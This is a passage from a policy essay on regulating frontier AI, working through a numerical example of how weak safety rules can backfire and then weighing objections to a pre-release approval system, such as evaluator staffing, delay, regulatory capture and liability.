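A government could regulate only the products that other companies build with a developer's general-purpose system, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make the products less safe. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and puts some effort into its safety. A specialist company then adapts the system and can make it safer still. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

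Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 2, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has two units of safety and each company makes a profit of 3.

The regulator now requires the specialist's product to have at least 1.6 units of safety. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.6 to stay in the market, so it adds none. Its revenue falls from 4 to 3.2, but it saves the cost of 1, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.2. The specialist adds all 1.6 units and earns a profit of only 0.64. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 2 to 1.6.

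Tougher requirements on both companies work better. If the developer must add at least 1.2 units and the finished product must have at least 2.4, each company adds 1.2. Each then makes 3.36 instead of 3, because it benefits from the safety that the other had to add. (These examples fix how the companies share the revenue, whereas Laufer and colleagues let them bargain over it.)

Their result is a reason to regulate the developer as well as its customers, but it doesn't show that weak rules always backfire. The developer can cut back only on safety work it would otherwise have done voluntarily. Customers will pay for a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes but may pay nothing for protection against an attack on strangers. If the developer was already doing little about that danger, a weak rule can't reduce its efforts much.

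### Objections to approval, and the replies

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. An approval agency would have to find experts for every leading developer.

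Reviewing models before release might not require very many people. If twelve developers each submitted six models a year, and six people spent six weeks on each model, the work would take about 56 people working 46 weeks a year. That is far fewer than the few hundred specialists Brundage and colleagues counted, though many of them already have other work. More money is also arriving. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months.

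Hiring more staff won't quickly improve the science of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than the ones tested. An agency could approve narrower releases, for instance to selected customers, until it had better evidence. It shouldn't present its approval as proof that a model is safe.

Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for drugs, since a new model may be out of date within months. *Certified Safe* partly avoids it by having the regulator and the developer agree on the experiments during training, which leaves only the testing and the decision for afterwards. A deadline for the agency would help too. Amodei worries that slow drug regulators will hold back medicines discovered with AI, and he wants those medicines approved faster. He thinks the balance is different for frontier models because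 their risks are more urgent. That distinction is reasonable, but delaying the models would also harm patients waiting for those medicines.

Critics also expect the companies to capture the regulator. Dave Karpf makes a related point about Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Rules that are expensive to follow could protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Politicians might also capture the process and approve the models of companies they like.

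Amodei would guard against favouritism by limiting the government's power to the four dangers he names and including protections against arbitrary decisions. Published reasons and a right of appeal would strengthen those protections. The hurried order against Fable 5 shows what can happen without such protections. Voluntary reporting is also open to capture, because the developer chooses the evaluator and controls its access. The risk of capture is therefore a better argument for changing who appoints and pays evaluators than for leaving release decisions with developers.

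Developers might also move abroad, or launch first in countries without an approval system. A country can limit this by applying its rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. Developers are unlikely to abandon a market as large as the United States or the EU over a review that takes a few weeks. But no national approval system can stop people from downloading weights published elsewhere, or stop foreign criminals from using a model against the country's citizens. For this reason Amodei wants an international agreement, but he admits that compliance would be hard to verify. Until there is one, approval protects a country best against models its own developers would have released.

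Finally, approval may blur responsibility. At present, if a model causes a disaster, it was the developer that decided to release it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks each company is responsible for safety and shouldn't release a product it lacks confidence in, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Once an agency or evaluator has approved a model, the developer can argue that it did everything the law required.

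Legislators can make approval necessary for release but not a defence against liability. The developer would then still pay for harm that the evaluator missed, so it would have a reason to keep testing after approval. The evaluator would be liable only for negligence or dishonesty, so that it wouldn't reject models just to avoid being sued. SB 813's original design would have done nearly the opposite, by making certification optional and reducing the liability of developers who obtained it.
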